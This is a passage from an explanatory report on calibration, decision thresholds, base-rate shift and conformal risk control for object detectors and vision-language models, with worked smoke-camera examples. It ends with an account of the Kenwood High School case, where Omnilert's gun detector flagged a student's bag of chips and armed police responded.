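The formula uses the true probability, which nobody knows. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the score is calibrated and is the only information available, the best strategy is to apply the same threshold to the score.

An overconfident score can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the camera gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.05, but only 5 of them show real smoke. Since 0.05 is above the 0.01 threshold, a crew goes out every time, and the 995 false alarms cost 995. Ignoring every box would have cost 5 × 99 = 495.

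Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a formula for this loss. If miscalibration puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold, it costs

(C_false + C_miss) × |share that is real − threshold|

per box, and otherwise it costs nothing. Here the loss is 100 × |0.005 − 0.01| = 0.5 per box, or 500 in total. If boxes scored 0.9 are real only 70% of the time, the score is wrong by much more, but this does no harm because both numbers are far above 0.01.

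The average calibration error is therefore a poor guide to whether recalibration will improve decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this with six hate speech detection models on 14 text datasets. Their formula predicted the benefit of recalibration well, with a squared correlation of 0.88, while the expected calibration error barely predicted it. The formula doesn't depend on the type of data, so it also applies to object detectors. But researchers usually measure a detector's calibration only on boxes scored above 0.3, which leaves out the scores that matter most at a threshold of 0.01.

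### Calibrated scores that don't help

If 2% of the smoke camera's boxes are real, a program that gives every box a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish smoke from cloud. At a threshold of 0.01 it sends a crew to every box, and at 0.03 it sends none. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use such a system to argue that calibration is "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for probabilities to be useful. They recommend judging probabilities by the average cost of the decisions that follow from them.

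Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real scores in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. They compared methods of scoring the answers that twelve vision-language models gave to questions about images. After recalibration, every method had an expected calibration error of 0.11 to 0.13, as did a program that gave every answer the same score. (That program was not perfectly calibrated, probably because the question sets differed in difficulty.) But the methods differed widely in how well they ranked answers, with average AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.74.

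The researchers also measured coverage, the share of questions a model can answer if at most 20% of its accepted answers may be wrong. A perfect ranking puts every correct answer above every wrong one, so its coverage is the model's accuracy divided by 0.8. The table compares this limit with the best single method for answers of each length:

| Length of answer | Average accuracy | Coverage with perfect ranking | Coverage with the best method |
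|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | 78% | 51% |
| One sentence | 68.7% | 86% | 65% |
| Long | 55.6% | 70% | 36% |

These figures cover all wrong answers, not only hallucinated objects. Seifi and colleagues conclude that better ranking would help more than better calibration.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration does so little here because, as with average precision, it mostly leaves the order of the scores unchanged. In their tests on small photographs with 100 possible labels, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but barely changed the gap to a perfect ranking. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap the most, because averaging their predictions can change the order.

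### Choosing a threshold from labelled images

Calibration is also unnecessary if someone has enough labelled images from the place where the system will run. They can try each possible threshold, add up the harm from false alarms and missed objects, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. Suppose the smoke camera's scores are far too high, so that boxes scored 0.2 are real 0.3% of the time, those scored 0.4 are real 1% of the time, and those scored 0.6 are real 8% of the time. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 0.4 on these scores gives the same decisions as recalibrating them and using 0.01.

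Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if accuracy never falls as the score rises. Elkan had already recommended choosing the threshold by trial for classifiers that usually rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues argue that adjusting the threshold saves no work, since it requires the same estimate of how accuracy depends on the score. This is true when estimating the whole relationship, but a single decision only requires the score at which accuracy crosses the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) similarly notes that if the threshold is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

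Both approaches need a lot of data when the threshold is low. If 1% of boxes with a given score are real, a sample of 1,000 will contain 10 real ones on average, but could easily contain 5 or 15.

Calibrated scores can be reused when the costs change. If a crew is already nearby and a false alarm costs only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2 / 99.2 = 0.002. Someone with calibrated scores can use this threshold directly, but someone with uncalibrated scores has to find a new one using the labelled images. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) presents this as the great advantage of recalibration, because doing it once is enough for every set of costs.

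### When the object becomes rarer

A threshold chosen in one place can fail in another because the object is rarer there. Calibrated scores also become wrong, but they can be corrected without new labelled images if the new base rate is known.

Suppose 10% of the camera's candidate boxes are real smoke in the dry season and only 0.1% in the wet season. By Bayes' rule, as with the ball on the baseball field, the odds before seeing the score (the starting odds) multiplied by L give the odds afterwards, where L is how many times more often real smoke gets that score than other things do. In the dry season, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so L = 9 / (1/9) = 81. If smoke and the things mistaken for it look the same in both seasons, L is still 81 in the wet season. The starting odds are then 1 to 999, so the odds given the score are 81 / 999 ≈ 0.081,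 which is a probability of 0.081 / 1.081, or about 7.5%.

The table below repeats the calculation for 100,000 candidate boxes in each season. It assumes that 8.1% of boxes with real smoke and 0.1% of all other boxes get a score of 0.9, so L is again 81.

| Season | Real smoke | Real smoke scored 0.9 | Other things | Other things scored 0.9 | Share of boxes scored 0.9 that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
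| Dry | 10,000 | 810 | 90,000 | 90 | 90% |
| Wet | 100 | 8.1 | 99,900 | 99.9 | 7.5% |

Elkan proves the general formula. If p is correct at a base rate of b, the probability at a new base rate of b′ is

p′ = p × (b′ / b) / [p × (b′ / b) + (1 − p) × (1 − b′) / (1 − b)].

This correction is needed however well the classifier is trained. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for the old base rate has to be corrected for the new one.

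The correction keeps the scores in the same order but changes which ones justify action. With costs of 1 and 99, a crew should go out once the score reaches 0.01 in the dry season, but in the wet season the uncorrected score has to reach 0.53. A box scored 0.9 in the wet season still justifies a trip, although about 12 out of 13 such trips will be false alarms.

The correction fails if the original scores were miscalibrated. If only 70% of the boxes scored 0.9 in the dry season were smoke, L is 21 and the wet-season probability is 2.1%, not 7.5%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating.

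It also fails if appearances change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an example where they stay the same, an outbreak in which a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms as before. It is doubtful that appearances stay the same for the smoke camera, because wet weather brings fog, which can look like smoke. If fog doubles the share of things other than smoke that score 0.9, L is halved and the probability falls to 3.9%.

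Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical image classification tasks. They selected test images so that some classes were up to ten times as common as others. As the class frequencies moved away from those in the development data, calibration got worse and thresholds tuned on that data were no longer the best. A correction that used only the new class frequencies reduced the average penalty per decision by 25% compared with no recalibration, and it still worked when the frequencies were slightly wrong. Some of this gain may have come from fixing scores that were already miscalibrated. The test also favoured the method because selecting images by class does not change how each class looks, whereas moving to another hospital might also change the equipment and the patients.

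Godau and colleagues suggest estimating the new base rate from medical records or epidemiological research. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead uses a labelled sample from the new place. It adds the same constant to the raw number z behind every score, chosen so that the average score equals the share of positives in the sample. In the smoke example, the constant would be about −4.7. But at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 boxes contains one real plume on average and often none, so the estimated base rate would be very uncertain.

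### Groups within an average

Scores that are right on average can still lead to bad decisions about particular groups. Suppose 2,000 boxes all have a score of 0.02 and 40 of them are real plumes, so the score is calibrated. Half of the boxes are large and include 38 of the real plumes, while the other half are small and include only two. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed plume costs 99, the threshold is 0.01, so crews go to all 2,000 boxes and the false alarms cost 1,960. Ignoring the small boxes would reduce the total cost to 1,160, with 962 for false alarms and 198 for the two missed plumes.

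Changing the threshold or recalibrating the score cannot achieve this, because all of the boxes have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the average loss per box from such differences is at most

½ × (C_false + C_miss) × (√(V + d²) − d).

Here V is the variance of the true probabilities among boxes with the same score, and d is the distance between their average and the threshold. In the example, the true probabilities are 0.038 and 0.002, so V is 0.018², and d is 0.01. The limit is 0.53 per box, and the actual loss is 800 / 2,000 = 0.40. If the average were 0.5 and V stayed the same, the limit would be below 0.02. Differences between groups therefore matter most when the average is close to the threshold.

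One remedy is to recalibrate the confidence scores separately for each group. This is easy for groups defined by box size, because the detector outputs the size of each box. But the system may be unable to identify the group that matters. For a system that inspects bicycles, the important group is bicycles with a missing wheel, and if the system could already identify those, it would not need the wheel detector's score.

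### Passing cases to a person

A system that can abstain has a third choice besides acting and ignoring, which is to ask a person. The idea goes back to C.-K. Chow in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Suppose a check costs C_ask and the person always gives the right answer in time. Asking is then the cheapest choice when

C_ask / C_miss < p < 1 − C_ask / C_false.

If having a person check the camera's picture costs 0.2, the system should ignore boxes with a probability below 0.2 / 99 ≈ 0.002, have the person check those between 0.002 and 0.8, and send a crew straight away above 0.8. The scores now have to be accurate near two thresholds instead of one. If there is no crew to send automatically and one person has time for 50 pictures a day, the scores only need to rank the boxes so that the system can choose the 50 most likely to be real.

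*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of abstention. In "ambiguity rejection", the model declines because the input could belong to more than one class, such as a grey smear that might be smoke or cloud. In "novelty rejection", it declines because the input is unlike its training data. The thresholds above handle ambiguity, but an unfamiliar object with a score of 0.96 would send out a crew without anyone checking the picture. Catching it requires a separate test, such as measuring how far its features are from those of known objects.

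Abstention also becomes less reliable when images change. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the corruption became more severe, the accepted answers fell further short of a perfect ranking because the classifiers assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

### Errors that no threshold can catch

A hallucinated object can score as high as a real one. The false cow that Dhamija and colleagues describe scored 0.96. A threshold high enough to remove that box would also remove every real cow that scored 0.96 or less. Recalibration would not separate the false cow from a real cow that scored 0.96, because both would get the same new score. The score might already be calibrated, if 96% of the boxes with that score are correct.

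This problem is extreme when a vision-language model states its confidence in words. Seifi and colleagues found that 80.7% of usable confidence statements were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct.

As a second signal, the researchers asked each question again, allowing the model to answer "UNKNOWN", and flagged the original answer if it did. Adding these flags to their best combination of scores raised average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79. But coverage stayed at 48% when at most 20% of accepted answers could be wrong. The flags probably caught mostly errors that already had low scores, and few of the confident ones. This is plausible because both signals came from the same model and the same image.

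### What remains of the argument

Confidence scores need to be calibrated when they are used in calculations, such as predicting how many alerts will be false, combining the score with other evidence, or adjusting without new labelled images when the base rate or the harm from each type of error changes. Ranking is enough for choosing a fixed number of detections to review, or for applying a threshold chosen on labelled images from the same conditions. Neither calibration nor ranking is enough to catch a confident hallucination, which requires evidence that the score does not contain.

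For the smoke camera, this evidence could come from an infrared sensor. Suppose the sensor detects heat for 95% of real fires and for 5% of other things. In the wet season, a box scored 0.9 has odds of 0.081. If the sensor detects no heat, the odds are multiplied by 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, and the probability falls from 7.5% to 0.4%. This is below the threshold of 0.01, so no crew should go. If the sensor does detect heat, the odds are multiplied by 19 and the probability rises to 61%. The sensor can therefore separate two boxes with the same score.

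This calculation requires a calibrated score. A simpler rule that doesn't need one would be to send a crew only when both the camera and the infrared sensor indicate a fire, although the crew would then miss the 5% of fires that the sensor does not detect.

Multiplying the odds also assumes that the camera and the sensor make their mistakes independently. A second smoke detector trained on the same photographs would often violate this assumption, because it might mistake the same cloud for smoke. Even the infrared sensor may not be fully independent, because thick fog can look like smoke on camera and also hide the heat of a real fire. A reading of no heat is therefore weaker evidence in fog than in clear air.

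## Setting a provable limit on errors

A threshold chosen on labelled images may allow more errors on new images than it did on those. Conformal methods use the labelled images to set a threshold that keeps the expected error on a new image below a chosen target. They work with any detector and do not need calibrated scores. The guarantee covers only the kind of error the user chooses to limit. Work on object detectors has mostly limited missed objects rather than hallucinated ones.

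### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the standard algorithm:

1. Collect n labelled images that were not used in training, and choose a loss, which is a number that measures the error in one image and cannot exceed some value B.
2. Compute the average loss over the n images at each threshold.
3. Choose the least strict threshold for which n/(n+1) × average loss + B/(n+1) is at most the target.

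Suppose the loss is 1 if a detector reports at least one hallucinated object in an image and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. With 999 labelled images and a target of 5%, the condition is 0.999 × average loss + 0.001 ≤ 0.05. The detector may therefore make errors in at most 49 of the 999 images, an average loss of about 4.9%. The algorithm in effect counts the new image as a thousandth image that also contains an error, which brings the total to 50 in 1,000.

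The proof assumes that the labelled images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any of the 1,000 images, counting the new one, was equally likely to be the new one. Someone who knew the right answers for all 1,000 could pick the least strict threshold that leaves errors in at most 50. The new image would then have at most a 5% chance of being one of the images with errors. The algorithm lacks the right answer for the new image, so it counts that image as an error, which makes its threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold can only remove boxes, so the probability of an error in the new image stays at or below 5%.

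With 99 labelled images, the same target allows only four errors, and with 19 it allows none. With fewer than 19, no threshold meets the condition, so the detector must report nothing.

To limit missed objects, the algorithm instead picks the highest threshold that meets the condition, because lowering the threshold can only reduce the number missed. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this version with a target of 10%, repeating each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. A network that outlines polyps in pictures of the gut missed 9.87% of the polyp pixels on average, and a multi-label classifier missed 9.96% of the objects in COCO photographs. The standard deviations across splits were 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points respectively, so the error in a single split was often above 10%.

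### Losses that can go up or down

The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. A count of false boxes meets this requirement because raising the threshold only removes boxes. The proof also needs a largest possible loss B, so the count must be capped, for example at ten per image. With that cap, 999 labelled images and a target of 0.5 false boxes per image, the average count on the labelled images may be at most 0.49.

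The share of boxes that are false can rise or fall. The street photograph with five detections shows this:

| Threshold | Boxes reported | False boxes | Share false | Largest share at this or any stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes a correct box, so the share of false boxes rises from a third to a half. With a loss like this, the average loss over the labelled images can dip by chance at a lenient threshold, and the algorithm may choose that threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then be almost as large as B, whatever the target.

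One repair is to replace each image's loss with the values in the last column, which never rise as the threshold gets stricter. This restores the guarantee, but it can make the threshold much stricter than necessary if the original loss fluctuates a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows more generally that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one more image barely changes the result. Using a loss that moves in only one direction is one way to ensure stability.

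*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the problem by testing thresholds separately. Someone fixes a list of candidates in advance and starts by assuming that each one's true average loss is above the target. A candidate passes only if the labelled images make this assumption implausible, which means that its p-value is at most some small number δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, one valid p-value is

p = exp(−n × [a × ln(a / t) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − t))]),

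where t is the target and a is the average loss on the labelled images, provided that a is below t. With 999 images, a target of 5% and an average loss of 3.4%, p is 0.049, so the candidate passes if δ is 0.05. An average of 4.9%, which was low enough for conformal risk control, would fail.

Testing many candidate thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A common solution is to start with the strictest and stop at the first failure. In return for the lower limit on a, the user gets at least a 95% chance that the labelled images lead to a threshold whose true average loss is within the target. This guarantee is stronger than that of conformal risk control, which limits the loss only on average over all the sets of labelled images that someone might have collected.

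### Railway signals and everyday objects

In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied the method to detecting signals on French railways. They took 3,414 images from videos of 41 lines. For detectors without extra training, they used 1,914 images to calibrate the method and 1,500 to test it. They kept every box scored above 0.3 and enlarged the boxes by a margin. The loss was the share of signals in an image that the enlarged boxes did not completely cover, and the target was 10%.

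With the DiffusionDet detector, 9% to 10% of signals remained uncovered, but the boxes had to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2, depending on the type of margin. When the loss instead measured the uncovered share of each signal's area, a factor of about 1.6 was enough. Two other detectors could not reach the target without extra training on railway images, because in too many images they detected no signal and there was no box to enlarge.

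This method limits missed signals and box error, but not hallucinated signals, which Andéol and colleagues left out of the loss. A box on a tree doesn't increase the loss, and can even reduce it if the box's margin covers a real signal.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) also set the score threshold. They first choose a threshold that leaves enough boxes, then a margin for the boxes and a set of possible labels for each one. Because both steps use the same images, the ordinary proof does not cover the second. They therefore compute two thresholds, using the more lenient one on new images and the stricter one to work out the margins and label sets, so that a new image has at least as many boxes as the calculation assumed.

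The experiments used 2,500 COCO photographs to calibrate the method and another 2,500 to test it. In one version, the loss for the first step compares only the number of boxes with the number of objects. If a picture contains three objects and the detector reports two boxes, the loss is 1/3. With three or more boxes it is 0, wherever the boxes lie. With this loss limited to 2%, the detector DETR reported an average of 18.9 boxes per photograph. COCO photographs contain about seven annotated objects on average, so most of these boxes could not have matched an object of their own.

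The second step limited uncovered area and wrong labels to 5% each. In the best configurations, this enlarged the boxes by about 6% and gave just over one label per box. The method therefore limits missed objects, box error and label error, but not hallucinated objects. An extra hallucinated box lowers the first loss whenever there are too few boxes.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated four of these experiments with the detector YOLOv8x. The combined error again stayed within its 10% target, but the boxes needed much less enlargement (in one configuration, a factor of 1.24 instead of 4.54). The original boxes probably needed more because of a software fault that misplaces boxes when pictures of different sizes are processed together. When Taylor and colleagues reproduced the fault, average precision fell from 45.1 to 10.7. The guarantee still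 held in the original experiments because the method enlarged the misplaced boxes until they covered enough of the objects, so meeting a conformal target is not evidence that a detector works well.

### Filtering claims in descriptions

The method in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) limits hallucinated objects and other false statements. It splits a description into separate claims, scores how well each one fits the image, and deletes those that score at or below a threshold.

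Suppose a description of the plate of pasta makes four claims, which score 0.31 for the pasta, 0.28 for the glass, 0.25 for the hallucinated fork and 0.22 for the napkin. The lowest threshold that removes the fork is 0.25, which also removes the napkin. The method finds this threshold for every labelled description and sorts the thresholds from smallest to largest. With 400 descriptions and a target of 10%, it uses the 361st, so at least 361 of the 400 would contain no false claim after filtering.

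The researchers tested this on 500 COCO photographs, using GPT-4o to judge which claims were true. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an error fell from 87.8% to 10.0%, and the filter removed 95.3% of the false claims.

The filter did so by removing roughly nine out of ten claims of any kind, which is why it caught nearly all the false ones. The reported F1 score implies that about 34% of the claims it removed were false. When the researchers deleted claims at random for comparison, the figure was about 33%, so the filter was barely better than chance at choosing which claims to remove. For GPT-4o-mini, only about 5% of the removed claims were false, again about the same as with random deletion. These are estimates from rounded figures, but the differences from chance are small for all four models tested.

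An empty description meets the guarantee because it counts as free of errors. Users can keep more text by tolerating some errors. When Li and colleagues allowed each description from Llama 3.2 Vision either one hallucinated object or up to three lesser errors, the median description kept four claims, whereas three quarters of the original descriptions had at least ten.

A better score would keep more true claims under the same guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports that scores based on the vision-language model's own probabilities led to fewer withheld answers than external checkers did. But Li and colleagues had found that CLIP worked better than the model's own probabilities for LLaVA-1.5. Their guarantee also depends on GPT-4o labelling the descriptions correctly. If it labelled a hallucinated fork as real, the method treated that claim as true.

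### Errors concentrated in a few images

A guarantee about the average image can hold even if the method fails on every image that matters. Suppose 2% of the bicycles on a production line lack a front wheel, and a detector reports a front wheel on every bicycle. It hallucinates a wheel in 2% of the images, well within a target of 5%, but it misses every defect the inspection was meant to find. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions.

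One response is to set a separate threshold for each group of images. Taylor and colleagues tested this on DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, with a target of at most 20% missed objects. With a single threshold, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the target in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every group and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

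Limiting missed objects led to many more false boxes at night. In the BDD100K driving scenes, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds reduced this to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Some of these are probably duplicates or badly placed boxes, but a driver or a braking system could not respond sensibly to so many. A limit on missed objects can therefore make hallucinated objects much more common.

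Separate thresholds, like recalibration by group, work only if the system can tell which group an image belongs to. Taylor and colleagues, for example, could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone.

One method lets the user state how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed object, then applies the corresponding threshold to the estimated probability that each box is real. This makes the number of false alarms a deliberate choice, but it requires calibrated probabilities. The probabilities were fitted on BDD100K and were very well calibrated on separate test images from that dataset. In DAWN's fog images, however, about 17% of the boxes with a probability near 9% were real.

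### When conditions change

The fog results show how a guarantee can fail when new images differ from the labelled ones. Patel and Jung (2026) studied this problem in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, looking at false detections of cars in data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They used the procedure from *Learn then Test* to limit the share of accepted boxes in each scan that were false, averaged over scans. This is close to a limit on hallucinated cars, although the false boxes also include badly placed ones and duplicates.

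Thresholds were chosen in one condition and used unchanged in another. If each scan counts as independent, errors exceeded the limit at some thresholds when these were applied to distant cars, to rain, or to a detector trained on a different dataset. In rain, the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank detections, did not fall, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The thresholds that still met the limit rejected most of the correct detections.

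A system can meet a limit on this share without being useful, because a scan with no accepted boxes counts as having no false ones. A system that reports something in fewer than 5% of scans meets a 5% limit even if every report is false. Patel and Jung therefore also give the share of correct detections that each threshold keeps.

Successive scans of the same street are not really independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of single scans, neither of their two datasets had enough recordings to show that any of their limits was met. With δ at 0.05, the p-value formula above requires at least 59 independent recordings to show that a 5% limit holds, even if none contains an error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. A 1% limit requires at least 299.

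When conditions change, the most direct remedy is to label new images and choose the threshold again. If only the mix of conditions has changed, the old labelled images can be reused with different weights. For example, if fog appears in 10% of the old images but 50% of the new ones, each old foggy image should count 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times and each old clear one 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. This works if the foggy images look alike in both sets and someone knows how common fog has become.

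Usually nobody knows exactly how the new images differ. Taylor and colleagues note that the guarantee for weighted images then includes an unknown error term, so the choice of weights is a matter of judgement. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which limits the share of errors among accepted outputs, does not claim to protect against such differences. Weighting cannot help with an unfamiliar object, such as a kangaroo beside the road, if no labelled image contains anything like it.

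## Gun alerts and emergency braking

A false detection is most dangerous when it leads to quick action. Some schools run object detectors on their camera footage to look for guns, and a false alert can bring armed police to a student. Cars and trucks brake automatically for obstacles, and a false detection can cause the vehicle behind to crash into them. Both systems look for something rare. The main difference is that people at a school have a minute or two to check an alert, whereas a truck has to respond almost at once.

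### The alert at Kenwood High School

After football practice on the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a program the school system uses to search camera images for guns, flagged him as possibly holding one.

The company's monitoring team reviews such an alert first. The team forwarded one image because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesperson said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The school system's safety staff then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for information. The school system and the police described this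 procedure in a joint statement, printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*.

The times below come from that statement, except 7:21, which comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with them review the alert and cancel it |
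| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:21 | The police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

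The principal made her call 11 minutes after the cancellation. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why, and The Baltimore Banner describes its findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message about the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people received the alert, including ten from the police. The school system told the investigators it had trained its principals in person but could not produce attendance records.

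UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If that is right, she passed on the alert with a doubt that did not reach the officers, who received a report of a person with a weapon.

The four students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and others. They allege that the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, they also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the school system says she did not know about it. No court has ruled on these claims. Omnilert has apologised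 for what the students went through, and points out that the safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes.

### What the detector responded to

The company blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general concluded that the detector had responded to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. In the image, he was holding an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket.

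The two explanations overlap, since both include how he held the object. The gun was hallucinated either way, but the hand would be a different kind of cause from the bag. If hands in a certain position usually hold guns in the training pictures, a hand in that position can raise the score for a gun, just as handlebars can raise the score for a missing wheel.

If the shiny bag caused the false alert, the company could collect pictures of bags and other shiny packaging to repair the detector. If the hand caused it, the company would need pictures of people holding phones, keys and wallets at the same angle, and any of these objects might be involved in the next false alert. Someone with the software and the original footage could test this by painting out the bag and leaving the hand unchanged, much as researchers did with the seals on the ice.

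The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes that the company had previously claimed its system distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. Even if that is true of most such objects, the system could still raise many false alerts, because cameras in a large school system film people holding things all day.

### The dispute about bias

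Allen and his friends are Black, and some of the complaints that led to the investigation alleged that the software targets students of colour. The inspector general found no bias, explaining that the software responds only to a moving object, not to a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts that the technology works properly on Black people, especially those with dark skin. He also questions whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white.

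The inspector general's explanation doesn't fully answer the first objection, because a detector can make more errors for one group even if race isn't an input. For example, in a poorly lit picture, a dark object may be harder to distinguish from a dark hand than from a light one, which could change the detector's score. A single false alert can't show whether error rates differ between groups, so testing this would require comparing false alerts per hour of footage for each group under similar lighting.

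The second objection concerns the staff who review the alerts. Even a detector with equal error rates for everyone would send them pictures of students, and they would still decide which students seemed dangerous. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also criticised what happens after the police become involved, because the school system loses control over the alert.

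### Why most gun alerts are false

Baltimore County's schools have had thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of them required contacting the police. We should expect a low figure when guns are rare, even if the detector is good.

Suppose a detector examines one million short video clips, of which ten show a gun. It flags 90% of the clips with a gun and 0.1% of those without one. It will produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the false alarm rate and the number of clips with a gun. Every row uses the same 90% detection rate.

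| Clips with a gun, per million | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

The first and last rows describe the same detector. If half the test clips show guns, a company can truthfully report that 99.9% of the detector's alerts are correct, but more than 99% of the alerts will be false in a school that buys it, because guns are much rarer there.

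These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the data needed to do the calculation for the real system: the number of guns that passed in front of the cameras, the share that the software detected, and the amount of footage. The figure of under 1% does not supply any of these. It is also not quite the share of correct alerts, because an alert about a police officer's own pistol, for instance, would be correct but would not require calling the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* and The New Republic nevertheless both report it as a finding that 99% or more of alerts were false positives.

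The students' lawyer claims the county has 12 false positives a day, which would fit with thousands of alerts over two years. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce a false alert about once every two years. If each camera supplied one clip every ten seconds for eight hours a day, the system would process 27 million clips a day, and its false alarm rate would be about one in 2.3 million. That is far below the 0.1% in the example, yet most alerts would still be false unless the system detected a real gun at least 12 times a day.

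The low rate may be partly due to the company's reviewers. If alerts reach the schools only after a reviewer approves them, as the lawsuit describes for Kenwood, that approval would be weak evidence of a gun, because fewer than one in a hundred of the thousands of approved alerts needed the police.

Independent evidence about accuracy is scarce. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, says in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody knows yet how well they work in the real world. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That count doesn't show how accurate the system is without the number of missed guns and false alerts.

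### What a better score would have changed

The alleged rating of 90% is hard to interpret because the accounts of the lawsuit do not explain what it measures. It may be an uncorrected score from the network. It may also be a calibrated probability for a set of test pictures in which guns were common. If half of the test pictures showed guns, correcting for a base rate of ten in a million would reduce 90% to about 1 in 11,000. (This is lower than the 0.9% in the first row of the table because most alerts there would have had scores well above 90%.)

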